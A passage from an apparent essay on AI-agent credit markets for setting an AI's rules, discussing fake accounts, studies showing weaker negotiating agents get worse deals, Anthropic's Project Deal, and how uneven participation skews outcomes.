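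A developer could also invite a random sample of people instead of allowing open sign-up. A fraudster could then open a thousand accounts, but none of them would receive an invitation. The values graph trial recruited a representative sample, so the approach is practical, at least for a short exercise in which most people have no say.

### Better agents win better deals

Someone who bids honestly from a single account can still lose out if other people have better AI agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over the prices of real products, from electronics to cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. When both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. The researchers then gave one side a weaker model:

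| Weaker model | Price when the buyer has it | Price when the seller has it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. They are changes in price, so a seller whose costs stay the same loses a larger share of its profit than the price change alone suggests.

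Weak agents also ignored instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best model, and the problem was worst when the budget was low. With generous budgets, agents bargained less. Some told the seller how much they had to spend and then paid more than the list price. An agent trading credits for concessions could make the same mistake by revealing how badly its user wanted something.

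These models are now old, and nobody received the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* used newer models and real belongings. Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget, for a week in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, but only one determined who got what. In two versions, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned people either Opus or the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*.

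Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item on average and Opus buyers saved $2.45, according to the newsletter aianalyse. The 186 deals totaled a little over $4,000, so each difference is more than a tenth of the average price. People with the weaker agent didn't notice they were getting worse deals. That is worrying for a market in an AI's rules, where nobody would have a list price to compare against.

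Agents can still be good at finding agreements. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over simulated supply contracts with incomplete information about the other side. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, though results depended on the models' capability. This suggests that agents with something definite to trade do better than the teams without budgets in *Worse Together*. But the joint figure doesn't show how the two sides divided the profit, and in a few deals one side accepted a loss.

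Tomašev and colleagues cite the haggling results and expect the gap to grow if agents negotiate at speeds no human can follow, since users with more computing power would gain a further advantage. Equal budgets don't solve this. Auctions leave less room for skill than haggling does, particularly if honesty is the best strategy, because a simple agent that accurately reports its user's wishes then does as well as a brilliant one. When lying helps, as it did for Dev, the user with the cleverer agent is likely to benefit. Giving up strategyproofness would therefore mainly hurt people with weak agents.

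Giving everyone the same agent, as Anthropic did in two of its markets, removes differences between models, but some people will still explain what they want much better than others. The idea is untested for decisions about an AI's rules.

### People who never take part

Many people will have no agent, or no time to instruct one. Participation has already been uneven in some trials. The Inclusive.AI study had no older participants, and most people who logged in to Deep Funding's jury app never finished. One Gitcoin round manager also told Miller and colleagues that donors "don't have the time to go and read" all the project descriptions, so they back the names they remember.

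Giving everyone equal credits can hide how much unequal participation matters. Suppose a chatbot has 60 older users who want guarded medical answers and 40 younger ones who want frank answers. Only 30 of the older users take part, compared with 36 of the younger ones. If each participant spends 100 credits on this rule in the pairwise market, frank answers win with a probability of 55%, even though most users want guarded ones.

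Paying a random sample to take part would reduce the problem. Researchers have tested this kind of recruitment for discussions and votes about AI, but not for a market. Alternatively, a default agent could spend the credits of people who don't take part, but someone would have to guess what those people want, and the people themselves might never find out how the agent had voted for them.

The organiser could also give larger budgets to participants from under-represented groups. Sana and colleagues tried the equivalent for raters, and it barely improved their model. In the example, each older participant would get 200 credits and each younger one about 111, which brings the chance of guarded answers back to 60%. This adjustment assumes that the older people who take part want the same things as those who don't, but people who avoid AI agents may well have different views about how AI should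 behave. The larger budgets also give younger users a reason to claim to be older, so the organiser would have to check everyone's age as well as their identity.
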